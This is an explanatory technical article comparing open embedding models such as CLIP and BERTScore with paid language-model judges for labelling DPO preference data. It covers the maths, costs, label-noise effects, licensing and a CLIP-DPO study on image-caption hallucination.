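# Labelling preference data with open embedding models instead of paid AI judges

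## Preference pairs, judges and embedding models

Preference data is training data that records which of two outputs is better. Developers use it late in the training of chatbots, image captioners and generators of pictures or sound, when the model already produces fluent output but still has to learn to produce what people want. Each example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two outputs, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The annotator is the person or system that decides which output is better.

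Human labelling is slow and expensive, so many developers pay for a large commercial language model to do it instead. An embedding model is a cheaper candidate. It turns a text, an image or a sound into a vector (a list of numbers) so that related items lie close together. Many embedding models are open, so anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware. Such a model can label a pair by measuring which output lies closer to something already known to be good. Whether it can adequately replace a paid judge depends largely on what closeness between vectors measures.

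### One pair, from prompt to training

A language model draws each next word at random from a distribution, so two runs on one prompt usually give different answers. Asked "Why is the sky blue?", it might explain in output A that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, and claim in output B that the sky mirrors the sea. In the simplest recipe, both outputs come from the model that is about to be trained. Other pipelines deliberately make the outputs more varied. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses many language models. For every prompt and model, it picks truthfulness, honesty or helpfulness at random as a guiding principle, then gives the model one of 11 instructions written for that principle.

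An annotator now marks A as chosen and B as rejected, and the pair is ready for use. A common way to use it is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a replacement for a more cumbersome procedure. Developers had previously trained a separate reward model on the pairs, to give each output a numerical score, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly. For a single pair the loss is

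$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and training minimises its average over the whole dataset.

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen output (w for "win") and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to output $y$ after prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. This copy is usually called the "reference model", which is unrelated to the reference answers discussed later. The difference $g(y)$ therefore measures how much more or less likely training has made an output. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its frozen copy, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$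 maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

At the start the two models are identical, so $g$ is zero for both outputs, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of B by 3, the bracket equals 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, and the loss falls to about 0.47.

The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons in which the probability that an annotator prefers one output to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their underlying rewards. Rafailov and colleagues solved the reinforcement-learning problem analytically and found that, at the optimum, an output's reward equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels in the difference and no separate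 reward model is necessary.

This loss uses only which answer the annotator preferred, not how much better it was or who made the choice, so a developer can swap one annotator for another without changing the rest of the training code. The more strongly the model's current ranking disagrees with the label, the larger the correction. If the model already favours the true explanation but the annotator chose the sea story, that mislabelled pair produces a larger correction than a correctly labelled one would.

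### What a judge does

A judge is a generative language model prompted to compare or score outputs. The pairwise prompt printed in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of biases in judges, is typical. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and pick the assistant that better follows the user's instructions. The model is told to consider several factors (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and not to favour an answer for its length or its place in the order. The question and both full answers follow. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict, A or B, in a fixed format that a script can use to label one output as chosen and the other as rejected.

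*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of AI judges. It compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with 58 expert-level human labellers, mostly graduate students, on answers to 80 questions. Researchers usually measure an annotator by agreement, the share of pairs on which it picks the same output as human raters. Coin-flipping gives 50%. On first-turn answers, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%, against a chance level of 33%. GPT-4 has long been superseded, but the human figure is still relevant because it shows that people disagree about a fair share of pairs, so we shouldn't expect any annotator to come near 100%.

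In the same experiments, swapping the order of two deliberately similar answers left GPT-4's verdict unchanged in only 65% of cases. Zheng and colleagues therefore called the judge twice for each pair, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

A judge is useful because developers can state its criteria in ordinary words, such as by asking in the prompt for short answers or answers fit for children. However, its verdicts may not follow those criteria. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by putting a reworded copy of a list before the original list, which added no information. Two of the three judges they tried rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, while the third, GPT-4, did so in 9%.

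### How an embedding model learns what is close

Embedding models learn by contrastive training, which needs matched items but no judgments of quality. The best-known example is CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network turns images into vectors and another does the same for texts. Each training step takes a batch of N images and their N texts, which gives N² possible image-text pairs. Training pulls the vectors in each of the N true pairs together and pushes those in the N² − N false pairs apart. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives over a billion false pairs per step. CLAP models apply the same method to sounds and text.

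For text alone, the matched items are typically a search query and a document that answers it. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), which describes a Persian search model, uses the loss in its simplest form. For the i-th query of a batch it is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + e^{s_{i2}} + \dots + e^{s_{iB}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\cos(q_i, d_j)}{\tau}$$

and the loss of the batch is the average over its queries.

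$B$ is the number of query–document pairs in the batch, $q_i$ is the vector of the i-th query, and $d_j$ is the vector of the j-th document. The fraction is the probability of picking the right document for query i out of the whole batch. Dividing by the temperature $\tau$, here 0.05, magnifies differences in similarity. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 become scores of 16 and 12, and after exponentiation the first counts about 55 times as much as the second.

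Newer models use the same basic method. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds "hard negatives", documents that resemble a right answer but aren't one, and *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) adopts its version of the loss. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places text, images and video in one vector space, also starting with contrastive training.

The wrong items in this training data are mismatches, such as a photograph of a harbour with a caption about a dog, rather than worse attempts at the same task. Nobody has ranked a well-written caption above a clumsy one. The model may still learn something about quality, because an accurate caption fits its image better than an inaccurate one. An embedding model is useful as an annotator to the extent that fit and quality overlap.

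### Cosine similarity, with an example

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

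To label the pair about the sky, a developer needs a reference answer, such as a sentence from a physics textbook. Suppose an embedding model turns that sentence into the vector (2, 1, 2). These numbers are invented, and real vectors are much longer (1,024 to 4,096 numbers in the Qwen3 text models).

| Item | Vector | Length | Dot product with reference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (textbook) | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | – | – |
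| Output A (scattering) | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 8 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Output B (the sea) | (4, −2, 4) | 6 | 14 | 14/18 ≈ 0.78 |

A has the higher cosine, so A becomes the chosen output. B has the larger dot product only because its vector is twice as long, and dividing by vector length removes that advantage.

Now suppose the reference came from someone who believed the sea story, and its vector is (2, −2, 1). A's cosine falls to 0 and B's rises to 16/18, about 0.89, so the label flips even though the outputs and the embedding model have not changed.

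A judge can work from the question, the two answers and a description of what "better" means, but an embedding score needs a reference to compare the answers with. This can be the image for a caption, the written description for a generated sound or picture, or a reference answer for a text. The prompt can serve as the reference when it contains the image or the description. A plain question is a poor substitute, because answers A and B are both about why the sky is blue. A reference is optional for a judge, but it can help. GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to maths problems in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt of Zheng and colleagues, and in 3 of 20 once the prompt included a reference solution.

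Some recent embedding models work a little more like judges. The Qwen3 text models accept an instruction along with the query, so a developer can specify what sort of similarity matters. The instruction changes the query's vector, but the score still measures how close a document's vector is to it. The same research group also offers rerankers, which read the query and document together and output the probability that the answer to "does this document meet the requirements?" is yes. This makes a reranker more like a judge than an embedding model is. An embedding model compresses each item into a vector before comparing them, so the cosine similarity can't reflect any information lost in the compression. However, the embedding model has the advantage that swapping the order of the two outputs can't change their scores.

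Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, give an example in which a statement that something should be legal scored 0.87 against a near-copy with "illegal" in place of "legal", but only 0.82 against a paraphrase that kept the opinion. An annotator working from these numbers would choose the near-copy, which expresses the opposite opinion.

### BERTScore compares token by token

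A text can also keep one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of one for the whole. BERTScore, from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, works this way. It takes token vectors from a language model such as BERT, whose training usually consists of guessing hidden words, so each vector reflects the words around it. Write $m(t, S)$ for the highest cosine between the vector of token $t$ and that of any token in text $S$. For a reference text $x$ of $|x|$ tokens and a candidate $\hat{x}$ of $|\hat{x}|$ tokens, BERTScore consists of

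$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} m(t, \hat{x}), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{t \in \hat{x}} m(t, x), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

BERTScore computes recall, $R$, by matching each reference token to the most similar candidate token and averaging the cosines. For precision, $P$, it matches each candidate token to the most similar reference token instead. If the two tokens of a reference have best matches of 0.9 and 0.8, and the candidate contains those two matching tokens and a third whose best match is only 0.4, recall is 0.85, precision is 0.70 and F1 is about 0.77. Missing content lowers recall and surplus content lowers precision, whereas a single cosine between two whole texts cannot distinguish the two problems. BERTScore still needs a reference, and it measures similarity, so a candidate that copies the reference but adds a "not" will probably match on nearly every token.

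### Three uses of embeddings

Papers on cheap preference data use embeddings in different ways that are easy to confuse.

A program can label a preference pair by scoring both outputs with cosine similarity or BERTScore and marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to rank image captions in this way. The method does not always work. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports training a model to reconstruct source texts, using BERTScore to select the chosen and rejected attempts for DPO. After DPO, the reconstructions kept slightly less of the source's gist and detail than before, whereas training on pairs selected with a judge's scores improved both substantially.

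Embeddings can also be the input to a scorer that learns from labelled pairs. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) feed vectors from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, into a reward model with fewer than 0.6 million parameters. The reward model learns which directions in the vector space go with being chosen, and doesn't use closeness to a reference. It trains on 500 to 10,000 pairs that another annotator has already labelled. In these experiments, that annotator was an existing reward model standing in for people.

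Embeddings can also help decide which pairs are worth labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) represents each pair by the difference between the vectors of its two outputs. One of the selection rules it compares sends the annotator the pair the current scorer is most uncertain about, in the hope of learning more from each label.

An embedding model replaces the judge only when its similarity scores determine which output is labelled better. A scorer trained on embeddings gets its standard of "better" from whoever labelled its training pairs. A selection rule reduces the number of labels needed, but a person or a judge still provides each one.

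## What each kind of annotator costs

Price is the main reason to label pairs with an embedding model. Providers charge for a language model by the token, at one rate for the tokens it reads and a higher rate for the tokens it writes. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, give the cost of labelling a dataset with paid judges as

$$\text{cost} = N \rho \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \frac{T_{\text{in}}}{10^6}\, p_{\text{in}}^{(j)} + \frac{T_{\text{out}}}{10^6}\, p_{\text{out}}^{(j)} \right)$$

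$N$ is the number of pairs, $J$ the number of judges, and $K$ the number of differently worded prompts that each judge receives. $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the average numbers of input and output tokens per call, and $p_{\text{in}}^{(j)}$ and $p_{\text{out}}^{(j)}$ are judge $j$'s prices for those tokens in dollars per million. The factor $\rho$ accounts for retries of failed calls. It is 1 if every call works and 1.05 if retries add 5% to the number of calls.

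*Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If Opus 5 is the judge and reads 1,500 tokens for each pair (the instructions, the question and both answers) and writes 100, reading costs 0.75 cents and writing costs 0.25 cents. Each label then costs one cent, and 60,000 labels cost $600. Showing the judge each pair in both orders doubles the total to $1,200.

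Using more judges and more prompts multiplies the cost in the same way. A study by He and colleagues used three judges with three prompts each on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset already labelled by GPT-4. The judges estimated how large and how reliable the difference within each pair was, and the researchers used these estimates to give each pair its own value of β in the DPO loss. This took nine calls per pair, or about 540,000 in total.

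The extra calls didn't reliably produce a better model. He and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and measured win rates corrected for answer length. Google's Gemma 3 4B reached 41.0% with all nine calls and 42.2% with the best single combination of judge and prompt. Qwen3 4B also did better with one call, while Llama 3.1 8B did better with nine (34.2% against 33.1%). The comparison favors the single combinations, because He and colleagues could only identify the best one after seeing the results. Still, a developer on a budget should probably start with one judge and one prompt.

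### What an embedding model saves

An embedding model generates no text, so the output term in the formula is zero. Output is expensive because a language model generates it one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each token, but processes all its input tokens together. If the developer runs the embedding model on their own hardware, the input term is the cost of the GPU time.

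The developer can also store the vectors and reuse them. Six outputs for one prompt form 15 possible pairs. An embedding model processes each output once, and the 15 comparisons then require only a little arithmetic on the stored vectors. A judge that compares two outputs at a time needs 15 calls, or 30 if it sees each pair in both orders, in which case it processes every output ten times. If the developer later finds a better reference answer, only the new reference needs embedding.

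A judge can also score all the answers to a prompt in one call. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), a paper on training a language model in repeated rounds, does this with GPT-4 for six answers at a time. Suppose that each answer has 650 tokens, and the question and scoring instructions together have 600. The single call then uses 4,500 input tokens, while comparing every pair in both orders would take 30 calls and 57,000 input tokens, almost 13 times as many. However, the single call doesn't show whether the order of the answers affected their scores.

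Judges also fail in ways that embedding models don't. Of the 61,023 pairs left after removing duplicates and empty records, He and colleagues lost 1,063 (1.7%) to problems such as timeouts, malformed answers and the providers' content filters. An embedding model returns a vector for any text that fits within its length limit.

The reference answers that an embedding model needs can cost more than the embedding. If Claude Opus 5 wrote a 500-token answer for each of 100,000 questions, the output alone would cost $1,250.

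### One training run at old and new prices

*Direct Nash Optimization* includes an unusually detailed breakdown of its costs. In its largest experiment, the researchers split 600,000 prompts into six rounds of about 100,000. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote five answers to every prompt, and GPT-4 scored these along with a sixth answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs, trained the model on them and started the next round with the improved model.

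Each round had three main costs:

- Sampling the five answers took 18 to 24 hours on 80 Nvidia A100 GPUs and cost about $6,000.
- Labelling used about 450 million input tokens and 60 million output tokens, and cost about $34,000.
- Training took 12 to 24 hours on 16 GPUs. The paper gives no price, but at the hourly rate implied by the sampling bill it would be roughly $600 to $1,600.

Labels therefore made up more than four-fifths of the cost of a round and cost about $204,000 over the whole experiment. Each round produced new answers, which needed new labels. By contrast, He and colleagues worked from a fixed dataset, so they could use one set of judgments to train four different models.

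The same tokens are now much cheaper. At Claude Opus 5's list prices, the input costs 450 × $5 = $2,250 and the output costs 60 × $25 = $1,500, for a total of $3,750. According to Adi, Anthropic's batch service halves both prices, which reduces the total to $1,875.

An open-weight judge can be cheaper still. Anyone can download OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b, and developers without suitable hardware can pay a company to host it. At $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, a round of labels costs about $104.

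We have to estimate the cost of an embedding pass. If we again assume 650 tokens per answer, the 600,000 answers in a round contain about 390 million tokens. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, and a reasonable guess is that it can sustain 40% of that. The smallest Qwen3 text embedding model, with 0.6 billion parameters, would then need about one GPU-hour, and the largest, with 8 billion, about 14. The sampling bill works out to $3 to $4 per GPU-hour, so the table uses $4.

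| Annotator | Basis of the estimate | Labels for one round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2024 | Reported bill | $34,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 and $25 per million tokens | $3,750 |
| Claude Opus 5, batch service | Half the list price | $1,875 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Assumed $0.15 and $0.60 per million tokens | $104 |
| Embedding model, 8 billion parameters | 14 GPU-hours | $56 |
| Embedding model, 0.6 billion parameters | 1 GPU-hour | $4 |

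The figures for the judges may be too low. By default, Claude Opus 5 reasons before it answers, and Adi notes that Anthropic charges for this "thinking" at the output rate. An extra 1,000 tokens of thinking per call would add $2,500 to the round. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the 2024 token counts won't apply exactly.

The embedding estimates seem at least plausible when compared with a real project. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese language models whose developers used a small embedding-based classifier to score 24.5 billion web documents. The scoring took about a day and a half on 128 Nvidia H200 GPUs, or about 5.3 million documents per GPU-hour. At that rate, 600,000 answers would take seven minutes on one GPU. A Qwen3 embedding model on an A100 would probably be slower, because the H200 is a faster chip and classifiers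 of this type are usually smaller than even the smallest Qwen3 embedding model.

If sampling still cost $6,000 a round, it would cost more than labelling with any current annotator in the table. But sampling has probably become cheaper too. With 650-token answers, the 2024 bill implies that each GPU produced only 50 to 60 tokens per second, which is slow for a 7-billion-parameter model handling many requests at once. If better software cut the bill to $600, Claude Opus 5 would again cost more than sampling, while an open judge at $104 would still cost much less.

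### Open judges are the main competitor

An embedding model costs far less than GPT-4's $34,000, but developers can also get cheap labels from an open judge such as gpt-oss-120b. Compared with that judge, the small embedding model saves only about $100 a round, and the 8-billion-parameter one saves about $50. The difference is small partly because gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs less arithmetic to read a text than the larger embedding model does.

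A paid AI judge costs $50 to $100 more than an embedding model, but it can follow written criteria and doesn't need a reference. That seems worth paying for in most projects, unless the embedding model agrees with people about as often as the judge does.

The difference in price matters more when there are billions of items to score. Liu and colleagues wanted to pick out educational web pages for training, so they had Qwen3-32B, an open language model, rate 450,000 documents, trained a small classifier on those ratings, and ran it on all 24.5 billion documents. At $4 per GPU-hour, the classifier's run would cost about $18,000. Having gpt-oss-120b read the same documents at $0.15 per million tokens would cost about $1.8 million, assuming 500 tokens per document. The classifier learned from another model's ratings and did not use cosine similarity. Filtering documents is also easier to do cheaply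 than ranking two similar answers. Preference datasets are usually far smaller, often tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and at that size an open judge is already affordable.

### What labelling errors add to the cost

Cheap labels are poor value if too many of them are wrong. We can estimate the effect of wrong labels by assuming that an annotator picks the better output with probability $p$, independently for each pair. At the start of DPO training, mislabelling a pair reverses the direction of its gradient without changing its size. The average gradient is therefore $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ times what it would be with perfect labels.

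The average also contains random noise, because pairs differ from one another. This noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of pairs $n$ grows, and wrong labels hardly change its size. To make up for a push that is $2p - 1$ times as strong, the noise has to shrink by the same factor, which takes

$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

times as many pairs.

| Share of labels that are correct | Pairs needed to replace one correctly labelled pair |
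|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 2.8 |
| 70% | 6.3 |
| 59% | 31 |
| 50% | No finite number |

These figures come from rough arithmetic, not experiments. They also treat agreement with human raters as accuracy, which understates the annotator's accuracy because the raters make errors too. If two raters agree on 81% of pairs, as in the study by Zheng and colleagues, and both are equally accurate and make independent errors, each is right about 89% of the time. An annotator that agrees with such raters on 59% of pairs would then be right on about 61%, and would need about 19 pairs to replace a correctly labelled one, about 12 times as many as a human rater would need. CLIP's agreement with human raters could realistically be around 59% on some image comparisons.

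Each extra pair costs more than its label, because a developer must also pay to sample the outputs. This considerably weakens the case for a cheap annotator. Suppose a paid judge and an open judge are both right 80% of the time, and the small embedding model costs $4 per round. The next table shows how accurate the embedding model would have to be to match each judge on the combined cost of sampling and labelling.

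| Sampling cost per round | To match Claude Opus 5 | To match gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 73.5% | 79.8% |
| $600 | 61.2% | 77.8% |

An embedding model can be noticeably less accurate than the paid judge and still save money, especially if sampling is cheap. To save money over the open judge, it must be almost as accurate. The open judge might be less than 80% accurate, but a developer can only find out by testing both annotators on the same human-labelled pairs. Embeddings look better when the outputs already exist, as in a public dataset, because the extra pairs add only labelling and training costs.

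Discarding some of the labelled pairs sometimes produces a better model. In a smaller experiment, *Direct Nash Optimization* compares a model trained on all 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs with one trained on only the 42,000 in which GPT-4 had scored the chosen answer at least one point higher out of ten. The second model won 11.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, against 9.6% for the first. GPT-4 still had to score every pair, so each pair kept cost 1.5 times as much to label. The developer of an embedding annotator could similarly drop pairs with nearly equal cosines. This would help only if the annotator is right more often when the gap is large, which the developer could test with a few hundred human labels.

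More data doesn't fix systematic errors. If an annotator consistently prefers the worse output in some type of pair, more pairs of that type reinforce the wrong preference in the model. Training in rounds makes such errors harder to correct, because each round builds on the model from the last. *Direct Nash Optimization* warns that the only remedy is to restart from the round in which the error entered.

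GPT-4 Turbo's answer is a natural reference in this experiment because it already exists for every prompt, but using it would introduce a systematic error. No answer can be closer to the reference than the reference itself, so the embedding model could never label the trained model's answer as better. In the third round of a smaller run, the GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answer in 64% of the new pairs. When the researchers kept only pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's answer won, the final win rate fell from 25.0% to 19.2%. That restriction also removed pairs made of two answers from the trained model, which an embedding model could still rank, so the loss from using GPT-4 Turbo as the reference might be smaller.

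### Terms of use and licences

Licence terms prevent some developers from using a commercial judge, whatever it costs. Liu and colleagues wanted to release their Japanese models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that permits commercial use. They therefore built their training data only with models whose licences were compatible with it, and excluded OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama.

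OpenAI's terms reportedly restrict using outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms do not let customers use its services to train competing models without express approval. Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 allow more, but set naming requirements for released models trained on Llama's outputs and add licensing conditions above a certain number of users.

A preference label is also an output, even if it is only the letter A or B, so restrictions of this kind might well cover it. A developer of a general chatbot has more reason to worry about them than someone training a model to caption photographs, but both should read the current terms before paying for 100,000 labels.

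Restrictions can also come with a dataset. Liu and colleagues check how other people's datasets were made and reject any that an excluded model helped to build, even if the dataset has a permissive licence. UltraFeedback would fail this test because GPT-4 produced its labels.

Open judges avoid most of these problems just as well as embedding models do. Liu et al. accepted both Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, and used the latter to rewrite part of their training data. Running either kind of annotator locally also keeps sensitive prompts on the developer's own machines and prevents the annotator from changing without notice. He et al. warn that a commercial model can change while its name stays the same, so they recorded the exact version used for every label.

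Not all open embedding models are free for commercial use. Anyone can download the weights of Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2, but its licence excludes commercial use. The Qwen3 embedding models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits it.

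## Image captions ranked by CLIP

Models that describe images often hallucinate, meaning they mention things that aren't there. A caption might add a ball to a photograph of a dog, give the dog the wrong colour, or say it is sitting when it is standing. By 2024 several groups were using DPO to reduce hallucinations, usually with pairs that GPT-4 or GPT-4V (its image-reading version) had labelled or written. Ouali and colleagues used CLIP to choose between captions because they wanted to avoid paid APIs. Captioning suits an embedding annotator because the image is the reference, so nobody has to write one.

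The researchers applied CLIP-DPO to LLaVA-1.5 7B, a widely used open research model, and to three sizes of MobileVLM-v2, a family designed for mobile devices. These models are now out of date, as is the GPT-4 labelling that CLIP-DPO was meant to replace.

### The pilot

Ouali and colleagues first checked whether CLIP could recognise hallucinations that LLaVA-1.5 could not. They took 1,000 detailed captions and had GPT-4 write three altered versions of each. One added an object, one changed an attribute such as a colour, and one changed a relation such as who is standing where. They kept only the altered captions to which LLaVA-1.5 gave a higher probability than the original. This left 61 captions with an added object, 76 with a wrong attribute and 119 with a wrong relation.

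CLIP scored the original caption higher in 83% of the cases with an added object and in 59% of the cases in the worst of the three categories. Each category had at most 119 captions, so the margin of error on the 59% is at least nine percentage points, and CLIP may have done little better than chance there.

The pilot also covers only the captions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong. GPT-4 wrote 3,000 altered captions, and LLaVA-1.5 gave 256 of them a higher probability than the original, so it already ranked the true caption first about 91% of the time. For added objects, CLIP would correct about 51 of LLaVA's 61 mistakes, but it would have to be right on about 95% of the other 939 captions to avoid introducing more mistakes than it corrected. Ouali and colleagues don't report CLIP's accuracy on those captions. Wrong labels on them would be especially harmful, because DPO updates a model most strongly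 where the label contradicts the model's own ranking.

### From 2.9 million images to 750,000 pairs

The images, about 2.9 million, came from data used in an earlier stage of MobileVLM-v2's training. MobileVLM-v2 models wrote five captions per image in response to five different prompts, and a large CLIP model, ViT-H/14 DFN, ranked the captions by their cosine similarity to the image. LLaVA-1.5 therefore learned from captions written by other models, although the paper presents the method as ranking a model's own captions.

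Several filters then removed unsuitable captions and pairs. The scores in the table are cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

| Filter | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Keep fewer images of text | CLIP scores are highest for these images, so they would dominate the data once a score threshold applied |
| Drop captions that score below about 28 | Pairs in which both captions describe the image badly |
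| Drop long captions | Unreliable scores, since CLIP learned mostly from short texts |
| Require a gap of more than about 2.0 between the two captions | Near-ties, where a small error in the scores decides the label |
| Require similar lengths | Teaching the model to write longer or shorter captions instead of more accurate ones |

CLIP models usually read no more than 77 tokens of text. The usual practice is to cut off the end of a longer caption, so the score can't reflect any mistakes there. Removing long captions avoids this problem but leaves the final data without long, detailed descriptions, where hallucinations are most common.

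Ouali and colleagues kept the passing pair with the largest gap for each image, which left about 700,000 caption pairs in the final dataset. Labelling took little compute, but sampling took much more because the models wrote five captions per image, or about 20 for every pair kept.

Another 50,000 pairs were answers to questions about an image. A version of Mistral 7B, an open language model, read the generated captions and wrote two questions per image, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. CLIP only filtered these pairs, first removing questions that scored below about 25, such as "What is the central focus of the image?", which scored 15. Rules then combined each remaining question with its right answer to make a caption, and CLIP removed the pair if this caption scored too low. Mistral labelled the right answers without access to the image, so a hallucination in the generated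 caption could become a "right" answer.

CLIP wasn't the only annotator, but CLIP-DPO needed no paid API to build its training data. It needed GPT-4 only for the pilot, and Mistral 7B runs on a developer's own hardware.

### What a large gap selects

In one of the published pairs, the chosen caption is "A man in orange shirt kicking a soccer ball" and the rejected one describes a group of people kicking the ball. This looks like a useful correction. In another pair, both captions mention two computers on a desk. The chosen one lists an Apple computer and a laptop, and the rejected one lists a laptop and a desktop computer. They seem to describe the same scene, and the chosen caption differs mainly by naming the brand.

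CLIP's training may explain this preference. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, work out what a scorer learns when its wrong examples are captions of other images, as CLIP's are. Apart from a scaling factor and a constant, the ideal score for caption $y$ and image $x$ is

$$s(x, y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is how often people would give this caption to this image, and $p(y)$ is how often the caption occurs across all images. Suppose that people would caption a photograph "a computer on a desk" 20% of the time and "an Apple computer on a desk" 5% of the time, and that these captions make up 1% and 0.1% of all captions. The ratios are 20 and 50, so the specific caption gets the higher score even though both are true and people would use the plain one more often.

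Li and colleagues point out that this kind of score measures association with a topic, and can be the same for an accurate and an inaccurate caption on that topic. They also tested this with a small scorer attached to Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text. When trained with captions of other images as the wrong examples, the scorer reached 99% accuracy on its training data but did worse than the untrained model on a benchmark of preference pairs. It did much better when the wrong examples were copies of the right caption with one detail changed, such as a blue fence instead of a red one. CLIP's training included few such examples, which fits its weaker results on attributes and relations in the pilot.

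A large gap between two CLIP scores makes the label more trustworthy, but the model may learn less from the pair. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) sorted the pairs in an existing dataset by how much higher CLIP scored the chosen answer than the rejected one, then trained LLaVA-1.5 on each quarter of the data separately. The dataset's developers had produced the rejected answers by weakening the image or inserting errors, so the labels did not depend on CLIP. On Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions, 54.7% of the model's answers contained a hallucinated object before this training. Training on the quarter with the smallest gaps reduced this to 41.3%, but the quarter with the largest gaps reduced it only to 52.7%. On AMBER, another benchmark, hallucinations hardly varied between the quarters, but training on the largest gaps produced the least complete descriptions.

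CLIP-DPO can't simply switch to small gaps, because its labels come from CLIP and are least reliable when the gap is small. But it chooses the pair with the largest gap for every image, which is stricter than its minimum gap of 2.0 requires. Picking at random among the pairs above the minimum might give the model harder examples without adding many more wrong labels.

### Results on AMBER

The main test was the *AMBER* benchmark (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which has 1,004 images, each with a human-made list of the objects in it. The model describes every image, and a script picks out the objects it mentions. CHAIR is the percentage of these objects that are not in the image. Coverage is the percentage of the objects in the image that the description mentions. A third measure is the percentage of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object.

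The model then answers 14,216 yes/no questions, such as whether the image contains a certain object. F1 combines precision and recall on the questions whose correct answer is "no". The overall score is

$$\text{AMBER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 - \text{CHAIR} + F_1)$$

so neither coverage nor the share of descriptions with a hallucination affects it.

The table gives the results that Ouali and colleagues report. HA-DPO is an earlier method that used GPT-4 to build its preference pairs.

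| Model | CHAIR | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucination | F1 on questions | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 74.7 | 83.5 |
| with HA-DPO | 7.2 | 33.6 | 19.7 | 80.5 | 86.7 |
| with CLIP-DPO | 3.7 | 47.8 | 16.6 | 82.9 | 89.6 |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 3.8 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| with CLIP-DPO | 4.2 | 38.9 | 10.8 | 74.9 | 85.3 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 4.8 | 38.7 | 11.1 | 76.7 | 86.0 |
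| with CLIP-DPO | 4.7 | 41.5 | 13.1 | 80.3 | 87.8 |
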